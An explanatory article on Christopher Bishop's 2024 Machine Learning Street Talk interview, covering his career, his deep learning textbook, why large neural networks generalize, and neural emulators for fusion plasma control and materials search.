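# Christopher Bishop's 2024 Machine Learning Street Talk interview on deep learning and AI for science

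## Christopher Bishop, the April 2024 interview and the textbook

Christopher Bishop is a British computer scientist, trained as a physicist, who works on machine learning, the design of programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. He is a Technical Fellow at Microsoft, where he founded the AI for Science team in 2022, and has written three textbooks on machine learning. On 10 April 2024 the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk published an 83-minute interview with him, prompted by the newest of these textbooks, *Deep Learning: Foundations and Concepts*. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, the technique behind language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. The conversation moved from the book to why deep learning works at all, what it can do for physics and chemistry, and whether it has produced anything that counts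 as intelligence.

### From fusion to machine learning

Bishop studied physics at Oxford and took a doctorate at Edinburgh in quantum field theory, the framework physicists use for elementary particles. Peter Higgs was one of his two supervisors. Wanting more applied work, he joined Culham Laboratory, near Oxford, to work on fusion, in which hydrogen heated to hundreds of millions of degrees turns into helium. While he was there, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, published a paper with colleagues on backpropagation, a method for training such networks. Bishop told Microsoft Research (2018) in a podcast that conventional computing had never much interested him, but a machine that could learn from experience did. He persuaded his boss to buy a workstation, taught himself to program and tried neural networks on measurements from the fusion experiments, which were big data by the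 standards of the 1980s. Almost nobody else in fusion had such a tool, so he published papers quickly, and one of his networks later controlled a plasma in real time. After a couple of years he left physics altogether.

Bishop's background in physics made the move easier. He pointed out in the same podcast that traditional computer science rests on logic, while machine learning needs linear algebra, multivariable calculus and probability, which a physicist already knows. He headed the Applied Neurocomputing Centre at AEA Technology, then became a professor at Aston University and set up its Neural Computing Research Group. He joined Microsoft in 1997 and ran its Cambridge research laboratory from 2015 until 2022, when he started AI for Science, a team that applies machine learning to the natural sciences.

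His current position there is slightly unclear. He was the team's director at the time of the interview, and Microsoft Research (2025) still introduced him that way on social media in October 2025. By April 2026 his official biography, Microsoft Research's *Christopher Bishop*, called him its "founder" instead. The same page describes him as overseeing a global portfolio of research on machine learning for the natural sciences, and doesn't mention a successor. Microsoft Research also changed its own head in March 2026, when, as GeekWire reported, Peter Lee moved to the new post of president of Microsoft Science and Igor Tsyganskiy took over. Bishop can safely be called the team's founder. He may also have handed over its day-to-day running in that period, but one changed word on a web page is weak evidence of that.

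### The interview

Machine Learning Street Talk is a podcast of long conversations about AI research. Tim Scarfe is its regular host, but the listing for this episode does not include the interviewer's name. Listeners' donations paid for the entire podcast in 2024.

Despite its title, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Prof. Chris Bishop's NEW Deep Learning Textbook!* (2024) spends under nine minutes on the textbook, a little before the halfway mark. The opening covers Bishop's career, the old dispute between neural networks and AI built on explicit symbols and rules, and his 2006 textbook. About a quarter of an hour then goes to creativity in language models and to GPT-4, which Bishop had tried before its release. The longest stretch, about 26 minutes, is about science, including the assumptions that physics allows a researcher to build into a model, the search for new drugs, and how fundamental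 the known laws of physics are. Four minutes near the end cover why deep learning works, just before Bishop returns to his early work on fusion.

Four months earlier, he had discussed many of the same topics with a Microsoft colleague, Ashley Llorens, on Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), and some of his positions are easiest to quote from that conversation.

### How a neural network learns

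A neural network is a long formula. Numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, go in, pass through layers of simple units, and come out as a prediction. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called parameters, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The largest language models Bishop had in mind in 2023 had on the order of a trillion parameters.

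Training sets the parameters. They start at random values. A program runs the network on examples whose right answers it has, and computes a single number, the error, that measures how far the predictions fall from those answers. Calculus then gives the slope of the error for each parameter, meaning how much the error would rise or fall if that parameter went up slightly. The program moves every parameter a small step in the downhill direction and starts again. This is gradient descent, and for one parameter *w* the rule is

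new *w* = old *w* − η × (slope of the error at old *w*)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Take a "network" with a single parameter that predicts *w* × *x*, and one example in which *x* is 2 and the right answer is 6. The error, as a square, is (2*w* − 6)². At *w* = 1 the prediction is 2, the error is 16 and the slope is −16. With η = 0.05 the first step takes *w* to 1.8 and the error down to 5.76; the second takes *w* to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07. Further steps close in on *w* = 3, where the error vanishes.

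Training a real network requires a slope for every parameter at every step, and calculating them one at a time would take far too long. Backpropagation, the method in the paper that drew Bishop away from fusion, calculates them all in one backward sweep through the layers. In practice, the program also saves computation by estimating the slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step, a variant called stochastic gradient descent.

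A low training error, the error on the examples used in training, proves little by itself, because a large enough network can memorize those examples. Researchers judge a network by its test error, which they measure on examples they kept out of training. A network that does well on those generalizes, and Bishop remarked to Llorens that without generalization there would be no point in building the network. Many different formulas fit any finite set of examples equally well. An inductive bias is any assumption, built into a model or its training, that favors some of those formulas over others.

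### A lockdown project

Bishop had long meant to update his 2006 textbook, *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, because it came out before the deep learning revolution. The 2020 lockdown gave him the time. His son Hugh had just finished a computer science degree at Durham and was about to begin a master's in machine learning at Cambridge, so they worked on the update together, going to the whiteboard whenever they could not explain something. They planned to add a few chapters, but soon decided that the field had changed too much and began a new book instead.

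Bishop and his son Hugh worked on the textbook for nearly two years. They set it aside when Hugh joined Wayve, a London company that builds self-driving systems, and Bishop started AI for Science. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 prompted them to return to it. Bishop told Microsoft Research that if there was ever a moment to finish a textbook on deep learning, this was it. They spent a last hard year getting it ready for the NeurIPS machine learning conference at the end of 2023.

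By then, the difficulty was deciding what to leave out. So many papers were appearing that a survey would have been out of date on publication, and Bishop thought the number of papers was intimidating for newcomers. He told Llorens that the book's purpose was to distill the "20 or so foundational ideas and concepts" that a reader needs to follow nearly any new paper. He also worried that modern software makes it almost too easy to train a network without any idea of what is happening inside it.

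The printed book has 649 pages in 20 chapters, which Bishop and Bishop designed for a two-semester course. It opens with probability and single-layer networks, then covers deep networks, gradient descent, backpropagation and regularization (ways of keeping a network from fitting chance patterns in its training examples). It then describes the main designs, including convolutional networks for images, transformers for language, and graph networks for data such as molecules. The closing chapters are mostly about models that generate new data, and the last covers diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise step by step. In the interview, Bishop named the material on diffusion and transformers as a favorite, partly because he had learned so much while writing it.

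Bishop divides the field's history into three eras, and each of his three textbooks belongs to one of them. The first was the era of neural networks, which *Neural Networks for Pattern Recognition* (1995) treated as a branch of statistics when many people took them for imitations of the brain. Neural networks then went out of fashion, and many other methods replaced them. *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006) belongs to this second era. It has 738 pages and 431 exercises, and Microsoft's page for the book advertises "a modern Bayesian perspective" and full coverage of graphical models, which are diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another. In the third era, deep networks have replaced most of the rival methods. In the preface to *Deep Learning*, Bishop and Bishop describe it as the successor to the 1995 book and only a companion to the 2006 one. It includes some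 of the older text in revised form but omits much of the Bayesian material. Its table of contents gives about 50 pages to transformers and about four to the section on Bayesian probabilities.

According to his Microsoft biography, the new book was Springer Nature's best-selling title in both 2024 and 2025. The biography comes from his employer and gives no sales figures, but the claim is specific enough that the publisher could easily contradict it. There is less evidence of the book's quality. The publisher prints warm endorsements from Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the three best-known figures in deep learning, but these are advertising. Teachers' reading lists are a better guide. *Online educational resources about deep learning*, a course page from KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, lists the book with three competitors and describes it as possibly the best supplement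 currently available. The University of Cambridge's *Signal Processing and Pattern Classification* reading list includes both the new book and the 2006 one, so the older book is still in use.

### Probability as the foundation, single estimates in practice

Why would the author of a celebrated Bayesian textbook write a successor with so little of it? The answer lies in what the Bayesian approach requires. Gradient descent ends with one value for each parameter, a point estimate. A Bayesian keeps a probability for every possible setting of the parameters and revises all of them as data come in. The revision follows Bayes' theorem:

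P(setting | data) = P(data | setting) × P(setting) / P(data)

P(setting) is the prior, the probability given to a setting before any data. P(data | setting) is the probability of the data given that setting. P(data) is the sum of P(data | setting) × P(setting) over all settings. Dividing each product by P(data) gives the posterior probabilities, which add up to one.

Suppose a coin may be bent. The model has one parameter, the chance of heads. For simplicity, it can only be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, each equally likely before any tosses. The coin is then tossed three times and lands heads each time.

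| Chance of heads | Prior | Probability of three heads | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.125 | 0.194 |
| 0.8 | 0.333 | 0.512 | 0.794 |

The point estimate is 0.8, the setting that fits best, and it gives an 80% chance of heads on the next toss. The Bayesian prediction averages over all three rows, weighted by the posterior, and comes to about 73%, because three tosses are not enough to rule out a fair coin. After ten heads in a row, the Bayesian figure would be 79.7%, almost the same as the point estimate. So the Bayesian approach helps most when data are scarce relative to what the model has to learn. It also shows how much confidence in the prediction is justified.

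The number of rows grows exponentially with the number of parameters. One parameter with three possible values needs three rows, two such parameters need nine, and a hundred need about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Real parameters vary continuously, so the sum in P(data) becomes an integral with one dimension for each parameter. Mathematicians can solve that integral exactly for a few simple models. RBC Borealis' *Bayesian neural networks* explains that nobody can write the posterior over a deep network's parameters as a formula, so practitioners have to approximate it. Gradient descent avoids the integral because it needs only the slopes at the current parameter setting, and it keeps working as data, computing power and the number of parameters grow.

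On Machine Learning Street Talk, Bishop described the Bayesian framework as the natural bedrock of machine learning but conceded that practitioners had turned to point estimates and stochastic gradient descent because those scale. He credited Hinton with holding on to neural networks while others were attracted by more elegant Bayesian methods. This is quite an admission from Bishop, whose 2006 book did a good deal to make those methods attractive.

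Yet he still treats probability as foundational. In 2018 he called Bayes' theorem, together with the use of probabilities to measure uncertainty, "the bedrock of machine learning", and in December 2023 he still called probability theory a "foundational rock". The two positions are compatible because point estimates also come from probability theory. The squared error in the earlier example follows from assuming that measurements scatter around the true value in a bell curve and looking for the parameters that make the data most probable. Weight decay, a common penalty on large parameter values, amounts to a prior favoring small ones.

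Bishop told Llorens that learning a probability distribution and compressing data are closely related problems, and language models are the best illustration of this. A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, and its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that followed. With logarithms to base 2, the error is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 3 bits for a probability of one eighth. An ideal compression program using the model's predictions would need the same number of bits to store that piece of text.

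A point estimate discards information about how uncertain the parameters are, which researchers still want. Søren Hauberg of the Technical University of Denmark lectured on the subject to doctoral students in 2026. In *Bayesian deep learning*, he promised to go "from basics, through why it fails, towards something sensible", and warned the students that the aim was not to sell them a solution.

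## Why oversized networks generalize, and when built-in assumptions beat more data

On Machine Learning Street Talk, Bishop described a pattern that classical statistics had not led people to expect. A large network's test error keeps falling even after its training error reaches zero, when it seems to have nothing more to learn from its examples.

The classical expectation comes from a trade-off between too few parameters and too many. Suppose a smooth curve is measured at ten points, each with a small error. A straight line has too few parameters to follow the curve and is wrong nearly everywhere. A formula with ten parameters can pass through all ten points, but it then reproduces the measurement errors and swings wildly between the points. Test error is lowest somewhere between these extremes, so a plot of test error against the number of parameters is U-shaped. *The Elements of Statistical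 Learning*, a standard statistics textbook, warns that a model with zero training error will typically generalize poorly.

### The second descent

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) extended the textbook curve of test error against model size to larger models. In one experiment they trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits, using 4,000 images of 784 pixels each. Every network had one hidden layer and ten outputs, and only the number of hidden units varied. A network with *H* hidden units has 795*H* + 10 parameters. It has to match ten target numbers for each image, or 40,000 in all, and it can do so once it has about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units.

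The test error followed the U-shaped curve up to that threshold, peaked near it, and then fell again as the networks grew further. Belkin and colleagues called this double descent. They found the same pattern in other types of models, including random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

Belkin and colleagues explain that a model at the threshold has just enough parameters to fit every training example, which leaves almost no choice of fit and forces a contorted one. A larger model can fit the same examples in many ways, some of them much smoother. They illustrated this by fitting ten points with simple networks, training only the last layer. With 40 units, the fitted curve was jagged and the overall size of the weights, by their measure, was about 695. With 4,000 units, the curve looked smooth and the size was about 159.

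Practitioners may rarely see double descent, because they usually stop training when the error on held-out examples stops improving, which hides the peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) cites this as a reason to doubt that double descent matters in practice. Larger datasets also raise the threshold, because fitting them exactly takes more parameters. Belkin and colleagues estimate that a million photographs in a thousand classes would require about a billion parameters, more than many image networks of the time had.

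The peak may also be due in large part to the point estimates that Bishop conceded practitioners had settled for. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, trained networks on small photographs in ten classes after replacing every label with a random one. The best possible prediction then gives each class a probability of one tenth, for a loss of 2.303 nats per image (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Near the threshold, individual networks averaged 8.659 nats because they assigned high probabilities to wrong classes. An approximate Bayesian average over many parameter settings had a loss of 2.303 nats. But Cheng and Spiegel write that the cause of double descent is still not well understood in full generality.

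### Two perfect fits

Bishop also said that training involves more than minimizing error. Many parameter settings bring the error to zero, and some generalize better than others.

Even a model with two weights can fit its training data exactly in many ways. If the model predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and its only training case has inputs (1, 2) and output 5, then any weights with *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 5 fit exactly. Weights (1, 2) work because 1 + 4 = 5, and weights (5, 0) work because 5 + 0 = 5.

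Now run gradient descent from (0, 0). The squared error is (*w*₁ + 2*w*₂ − 5)², and its slopes are

for *w*₁: 2(*w*₁ + 2*w*₂ − 5)

for *w*₂: 4(*w*₁ + 2*w*₂ − 5)

The second slope is always twice the first, so every step changes *w*₂ by twice as much as *w*₁. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weights go to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75), and approach (1, 2). They never reach (5, 0), although the error is just as low there. Starting from (4, −2), the same procedure ends at (5, 0).

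Of all the pairs that fit, (1, 2) has the smallest sum of squares, 5, compared with 25 for (5, 0). Gradient descent from zero therefore has an inductive bias toward small weights, even though the error contains no term that favors them. Belkin and colleagues note that the same holds for a network in which only the last layer learns. For networks in which every layer learns, they considered the evidence significant but incomplete.

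But small weights are not always right. On new inputs (2, 1), the first pair predicts 4 and the second predicts 10. The training case fits both pairs, so the true rule could be "the first input plus twice the second", which makes 4 correct, or "five times the first input", which makes 10 correct.

The "no free lunch" theorem makes this general. Of all the possible ways to label a set of inputs yes or no that agree with the training examples, exactly half label any given new input yes. Averaged over all of them, every learning method is right about new inputs half the time, so a trillion-parameter network does no better than a coin flip. In his conversation with Llorens for Microsoft Research, Bishop drew the lesson that learning from data requires assumptions. Some 35 years ago, researchers supplied most of these assumptions by hand, coding expert knowledge into the features that a small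 network received. A large transformer relies on far fewer, but it still has some, such as its built-in attention mechanism, which weighs the pieces of a text against one another.

### How much existing theory explains

Bishop called the reason networks generalize so well an open question, and compared it to neuroscience, where describing the parts does not explain why the whole works. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher at New York University, thinks much less is open than people suppose. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), he argues that double descent and the harmless fitting of noise also occur in simple linear models, and that theory from before the deep learning era covers them.

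Wilson's main idea is the soft inductive bias, which allows every solution but favors simple ones when several fit, whereas a hard bias rules some solutions out. One example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty of γ*ʲw*² for each coefficient *w* on *xʲ*, with γ greater than 1. If γ is 2, the penalty for a coefficient of 1 is 2 on *x* and 1,024 on *x*¹⁰. The model then fits a straight line to data that lie on one, and uses higher terms only when it can't fit the data well without them. Wilson fitted a 15th-order polynomial of this kind to three problems, and at every training set size it did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalized 15th-order polynomial.

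One example Wilson criticizes comes from Bishop's own 2006 textbook. It uses P(data), the denominator of Bayes' theorem, to compare models, and a polynomial of intermediate order scores best. Wilson attributes this result to a bad prior, which treats coefficients of all orders alike. With a prior that disfavored higher-order coefficients, the best score could have gone to a polynomial of any order, however high.

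Wilson also disputes that the training process matters much. Other researchers have found that networks generalize nearly as well without the randomness of stochastic gradient descent. Some drew parameters at random until a setting fit the training data, and got competitive results. Wilson's explanation is that settings that fit and generalize well take up far more of the parameter space than settings that fit but generalize poorly.

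*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a version of this for a network of width *W* and depth *D* whose parameters are drawn uniformly at random from all the settings that fit the data. If a much smaller network, of width *w* and depth *d*, could also explain the data, the large one generalizes once the number of examples is large compared with *w* × *d* × *W* × *D*, ignoring constants and logarithms. For example, a network 1,000 units wide and 10 layers deep has more than nine million parameters, but if a network 10 units wide and 3 layers deep could explain the data, the product is only 300,000. The result holds because a large network can reproduce a small one in an enormous number of ways, so solutions equivalent to the small network make up most of the settings that fit the data.

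This weakens Bishop's emphasis on training but doesn't refute it. In the two-weight model, good solutions are not so plentiful, and the starting point determines the outcome. Deep networks are different, but finding a large one's parameters by random draws is impractical, and Wilson grants that stochastic training can improve generalization. Madhow and Wang's result also depends on a simple explanation existing, which is an assumption about the world of the kind the no free lunch theorem requires.

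The formal part of Wilson's case is a bound on test error. For a model whose error rate lies between 0 and 1,

test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/*P*) + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*]

where *n* is the number of examples, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and *P* is the probability that a prior, chosen before seeing the data, gives to the trained model. A model that compresses to *C* bits can have a *P* of about 2 to the power −*C*. With 50,000 examples and a δ of 5%, a network that compresses to 1,000 bytes has a test error at most 24 percentage points above its training error. At 100,000 bytes the margin exceeds 200 points, and the bound is worthless. So the number of parameters does not matter in itself, but the compressed size does. Wilson cites one such calculation that puts the error of a network with millions of parameters at no more than 16.6% on a standard image test.

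Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, reply that a tight bound need not explain generalization. They analyzed the kind of bound behind that figure and found that most of it came from the compressed network's training error, which was large and rose with the amount of data. The complexity term hardly changed with the number of examples, or between easy digits and harder photographs. In their view, the bound mostly measures how good the compression is. This is a serious objection to that calculation but a weaker one to the idea of soft biases, because the measure they prefer, the probability that random weights fit the training data, is itself a measure of inductive bias.

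In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), Finzi, Kapoor, Wilson and colleagues derived generalization bounds for Pythia, a family of open language models, at points in training where a model had seen about 20 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter. In a typical case, the test error of a compressed version is at most about 1.8 nats per token above the original model's training error of about 2. Random guessing would score about 11, so the bound is informative. Two of its terms also shrink as models grow. But these models have fewer parameters than training tokens and never come near zero training error, so this is not quite Bishop's puzzle. Finzi and colleagues add that their argument shows the models are simple relative to their data but doesn't explain why.

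Why oversized networks generalize was still an open question two years after the interview, so Bishop's description remained fair. Wilson shows convincingly that their good generalization does not contradict statistics, but still calls it a "fascinating open question" why larger networks have a stronger bias toward simplicity. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) see a theory emerging from solvable toy models and simple empirical laws, but they also write that no unified framework explains why or how networks succeed, and that theory plays little role in everyday practice.

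### Bishop's answer to "The Bitter Lesson"

If assumptions are unavoidable, researchers have to decide how many to build in. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a famous 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", that researchers keep building human knowledge into their systems, which helps at first, but that general methods with more computing power and data then overtake this approach.

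On Machine Learning Street Talk, Bishop accepted the lesson for most of AI but made an exception for science. The rules people write down for language are their observations about its structure, and a network can extract that structure from text better than a linguist can specify it. Physics, by contrast, has laws and symmetries that hold exactly, such as the conservation of energy. In Bishop's example for Microsoft Research, the energy of a molecule in a vacuum does not depend on which way the molecule is facing. Building this symmetry into a network rules out only wrong answers, so it shrinks the set of candidate solutions without introducing error.

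Bishop's second reason was that scientific training data can be scarce, because they often come from simulations that require a lot of computation. He compared the situation to machine learning 10 or 20 years earlier. The two reasons depend on each other. An exact assumption stays true as data accumulate, but it can become unnecessary, because with enough examples a network may learn the symmetry itself.

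Llorens asked whether building known physics into a model might stop it from discovering new physics. Bishop replied that the fundamental equations for drugs and materials are well established. But scientists can solve those equations exactly only for very small systems. For larger ones they rely on approximate laws, some partly empirical, and Bishop saw room there for learning new physics. This limits the exception, because an approximate law built rigidly into a model is open to the same objection as a linguist's rule.

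### Built in, or learned from rotated copies

A researcher can impose a symmetry through the network's architecture or through its training examples. Suppose one atom sits at (0, 0) and another at (3, 4). A quarter turn moves the second atom to (−4, 3), but the distance between them is still 5. A network that receives only distances therefore gets the same input for every orientation and predicts the same energy, even before training. For quantities with a direction, such as the force on an atom, designers choose layers whose outputs rotate with the molecule.

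The alternative is data augmentation, which Bishop mentioned in the interview. The network receives raw coordinates and trains on rotated copies of each molecule, all with the same energy as the original. This works with any architecture and takes little extra code, but the network satisfies the symmetry only approximately and has to learn many orientations. A grid with steps of about 15 degrees has more than 4,000. In practice, a program applies a new random rotation each time it presents a molecule, and the network has to generalize to orientations that weren't in its training data.

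The special layers that build assumptions into a network can be slow, and Bishop described the research problem as building in the physics while keeping the computation efficient. A designer can also assume too much. Mirror-image molecules have identical distances between their atoms, so a network that receives only distances cannot distinguish them, although a protein may bind one and not the other.

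Wilson reports on a compromise, a soft bias that encourages a network to respect a symmetry without forcing it to. He helped develop the method in 2021. On molecules, it did as well as a network with rotational symmetry built in, and it needed very little data to become almost perfectly symmetric. It did much better than the rigid design where the symmetry in the data was only approximate. These results support half of Bishop's position, since the assumption was valuable but strictly enforcing it gained nothing.

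The best-known case against building symmetry in is AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind published in May 2024, a month after the interview. It predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together. In AlphaFold 2, the part that places atoms in space had rotational symmetry built in. For AlphaFold 3, the developers replaced that part with a diffusion model that works directly on atomic coordinates. They left the symmetry out to keep the model simple, and trained it on randomly rotated and shifted structures instead. The new system handled a much wider range of molecules and was more accurate on protein complexes. But on one benchmark, 4.4% of its predictions gave a molecule the wrong handedness, a mistake that a stricter design could have ruled out.

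AlphaFold 3 is evidence that a scientific model doesn't need its symmetries built into the architecture. It is weaker evidence against physical assumptions in general, because training on randomly rotated structures conveys the same assumption through the data. It also isn't a controlled comparison, since the developers changed much else at the same time. They had a large public archive of measured protein structures to train on. A team that needs hours of computing to generate each example has a stronger reason to build the symmetry in.

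## Neural networks as fast substitutes for scientific simulators

Bishop first encountered slow-to-generate training data at Culham, where each example took minutes to compute. The physicists there had a simulator, a program that computes a system's behavior by solving its equations numerically. It was accurate but far too slow to steer an experiment, so Bishop and his colleagues used its results to train an emulator, a neural network that produces nearly the same output much faster. He returned to this project near the end of the interview as an early example of a method that his team at Microsoft now applies to molecules, materials and the weather.

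### Controlling a plasma in 50 microseconds

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vacuum vessel in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles. Early tokamaks used plasmas with a circular cross-section, which is fairly easy to control. COMPASS, the tokamak at Culham, could also produce ellipses and bean shapes. Plasmas with these shapes hold heat better, but maintaining the shape requires adjusting the currents in several magnet coils at once. Nobody knows the pressure and current inside the plasma well enough to set the coils in advance, so the controller must determine the shape and correct it continually, about every 50 microseconds.

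The plasma's shape follows from the Grad-Shafranov equation, which describes the balance between the plasma's pressure and the magnetic forces on it. *Real-Time Control of a Tokamak Plasma Using Neural Networks* (1994), by Bishop, Haynes and colleagues, reports that one numerical solution took several minutes on a fast workstation. Three minutes is 3.6 million times as long as 50 microseconds. That roughly agrees with Bishop's recollection in *NeurIPS 2024*, a Microsoft podcast with Strickland, that solving the equation directly was "about a million times too slow".

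The solver also calculated in the wrong direction. It starts with a plasma and calculates the readings that magnetic sensors around the vessel would give, whereas the controller has the readings and needs the plasma's shape. Members of the same team, Windsor, Haynes and colleagues (1994), explain in *On-line control of the COMPASS-D tokamak using a neural network* that no easy formula reverses the calculation. Solved cases get around this because each one pairs a shape with its readings, and a network can learn to predict either one from the other.

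To describe a shape with a few numbers, Bishop and colleagues wrote the plasma's boundary as

R(θ) = R₀ + *a* cos(θ + δ sin θ)

Z(θ) = Z₀ + *a*κ sin θ

where R is the distance from the tokamak's central axis and Z is the height. As θ runs through a full turn, the point (R, Z) traces the boundary. R₀ and Z₀ locate the center, *a* is half the width, and δ makes the outline more triangular. The elongation κ is the ratio of height to width, so a plasma with κ = 1.5 is one and a half times as tall as it is wide.

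The team solved the equation for more than 2,000 plasmas, covering the range of positions and shapes that COMPASS could produce. Each solution took four minutes, so the full set required more than 130 hours of computing. They chose 16 of the 120 available magnetic signals as inputs, adding them one at a time according to how much each improved a linear prediction. They also divided the signals by the total plasma current to build in an exact symmetry, since scaling all the currents equally leaves the shape unchanged. The best network had 16 hidden units and a normalized test error of 11.7, which was 36% lower than the 18.3 of the best possible linear formula, the kind of method that many tokamaks then used.

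The processors of the time were too slow to run the network in real time, so the team built it as a circuit. Voltages carried the signals, and digital memory held the parameters. Pairs of transistors supplied the nonlinear function. Their response changed with temperature, so the designers used a chip with five transistors close together: two for computing, one as a heater and two as thermometers. The first version had room for only four hidden units, or about 80 parameters.

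In the first live test, this small network controlled only the elongation. The plasma followed the steps the operators had programmed with a typical error of about 0.07 on values up to 1.5 (roughly 5%), measured against full solutions computed afterward. The network also estimated the plasma's position, but the team only recorded those estimates. Bishop and colleagues described the experiment as the first use of neural networks for real-time feedback control of a tokamak plasma.

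Windsor and colleagues later used a network with 32 inputs and 15 hidden units to estimate the height of the plasma's upper edge, with an error of around 3 mm. When they programmed a 20 mm rise partway through a pulse, television pictures showed the glowing plasma moving. Networks with more than about 15 hidden units fitted the training cases better but did worse on new ones, so the classical warning against oversized networks applied in this case.

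### From COMPASS to SPARC

Fusion researchers are still training networks on the same equation. The American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building SPARC, a tokamak meant to release more energy from fusion than it takes to heat the plasma. In *Magnetic Control with an Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network* (2025), Wang, Mele and colleagues argue that SPARC will need extremely precise magnetic control and may have to change the plasma's shape during a pulse to manage the heat reaching the walls.

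Bishop's network estimated the plasma's existing shape from magnetic readings, but theirs takes the shape that the operators want, together with estimates of conditions inside the plasma, and gives the coil currents that should produce it. They did their experiments on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, and have applied the network to SPARC only in simulation.

Wang, Mele and colleagues (2026) published the full results a year later in *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control*. They computed up to 2.2 million solutions, about a thousand times as many as Bishop's team, and trained one network in about six hours on a single graphics processor. On cases kept out of training, its median error was about 18 amperes per coil, well within what TCV's operators accept as measurement error. In an experiment, the plasma's boundary was about 7 mm off target overall. For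 one asymmetric shape, the new method beat TCV's standard controller but did worse than an existing method that continuously measures and corrects the shape.

In one demonstration, the controller began a deliberate early shutdown. A separate protection system treated the fast drop in plasma current as an accident and disabled some of the hardware, which caused a real disruption. The network had worked, but it also had to work with older equipment whose designers had not expected it.

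Wang and colleagues also suggest that a fast enough solver might one day make the network unnecessary, which could be desirable in a reactor where safety matters most. Researchers are still working on Bishop's original task. *Experimental validation of a fast control-oriented, physics-informed surrogate model* (2026) describes a network that reconstructs the plasma's state on TCV, and cites the COMPASS paper.

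### When an emulator pays for itself

Bishop calls training emulators on simulations the "fifth paradigm" of scientific discovery. The computer scientist Jim Gray had named four: experiment, theory written as equations, computer simulation, and the analysis of very large datasets. In the fifth, machine learning uses data from simulation instead of measurement. Bishop told Strickland that the emulators are usually 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than the simulators. "Paradigm" is a grand word for a method that depends on simulation and that his own team used on a workstation around 1990. His better argument is that deep networks have extended the method to far more problems.

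A speedup of 1,000 for each query does not make a whole project 1,000 times faster, because somebody has to pay for the training data. Suppose one simulation costs *s*, the training set needs *n* of them, training costs *t*, and each query to the finished emulator costs *e*. Answering *q* queries with the simulator costs *qs*. Doing the same with an emulator costs *ns* + *t* + *qe*. The two are equal when

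*q* = (*ns* + *t*) / (*s* − *e*)

Suppose a simulation takes one hour, the training set contains 10,000 simulations, training takes 500 hours, and an emulator query takes a thousandth of an hour. The emulator then breaks even at 10,500 / 0.999, or about 10,511 queries.

| Queries | Simulator (hours) | Emulator, including training (hours) | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,510 | 0.95 |
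| 100,000 | 100,000 | 10,600 | 9.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 11,500 | 87 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 110,500 | 905 |

An emulator is therefore well worth building to answer a hundred million questions, but not a few thousand. That can change if an archive of simulations already exists, as it does for the weather, because a new team can then get its training data with little or no new simulation. It can also change if the answer has to arrive within 50 microseconds, as at Culham, because the simulator is too slow however much is spent on it.

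Emulators are well suited to searching for new materials. In *Keynote* (2024), a talk for Microsoft a month before the interview, Bishop described a search through more than 32 million candidates for a battery electrolyte that would replace some of the lithium with cheaper sodium. Microsoft's researchers trained an emulator on approximate solutions of Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of quantum physics, and it screened materials more than 1,000 times faster than the usual calculation. Bishop said this cut the computation from many years to 80 hours. He didn't say how much computation the training data took, but with so many candidates it would have to be enormous to outweigh the time saved. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory made the best candidate and built test batteries with 70% less lithium than a standard battery.

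Published speedups are worth checking against the speeds they are based on. Stanford HAI's *How AI is Transforming Scientific Discovery While Keeping Humans at the Center* reports that Samudra, an ocean emulator, is 1,000 times faster than traditional models. But it also reports that Samudra simulates 1,000 years a day and earlier models simulate 12, which would make Samudra only about 83 times faster.

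### Weather, chemistry and inherited errors

A fast emulator is of little use if its answers are wrong, and it is least reliable outside the range of its training data. For example, the straight line that best fits *x*² between 0 and 1 is *x* − 1/6. It is never more than 0.17 off in that range, but at *x* = 3 it gives 2.83 instead of 9. Testing the line on more points between 0 and 1 would not reveal this error. A neural network can fit curves, but its training data do not constrain it outside their range either. One of the training scans for the TCV network covered elongations from 1.3 to 1.7, so a low test error in that range doesn't measure the network's accuracy for a plasma with an elongation of 2.

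In weather forecasting, for example, researchers in Switzerland and Germany reported in 2025 that the leading conventional model still beat several AI models, including Google DeepMind's GraphCast, on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. Records are by definition outside the range of past data, but a conventional model's equations still apply to them.

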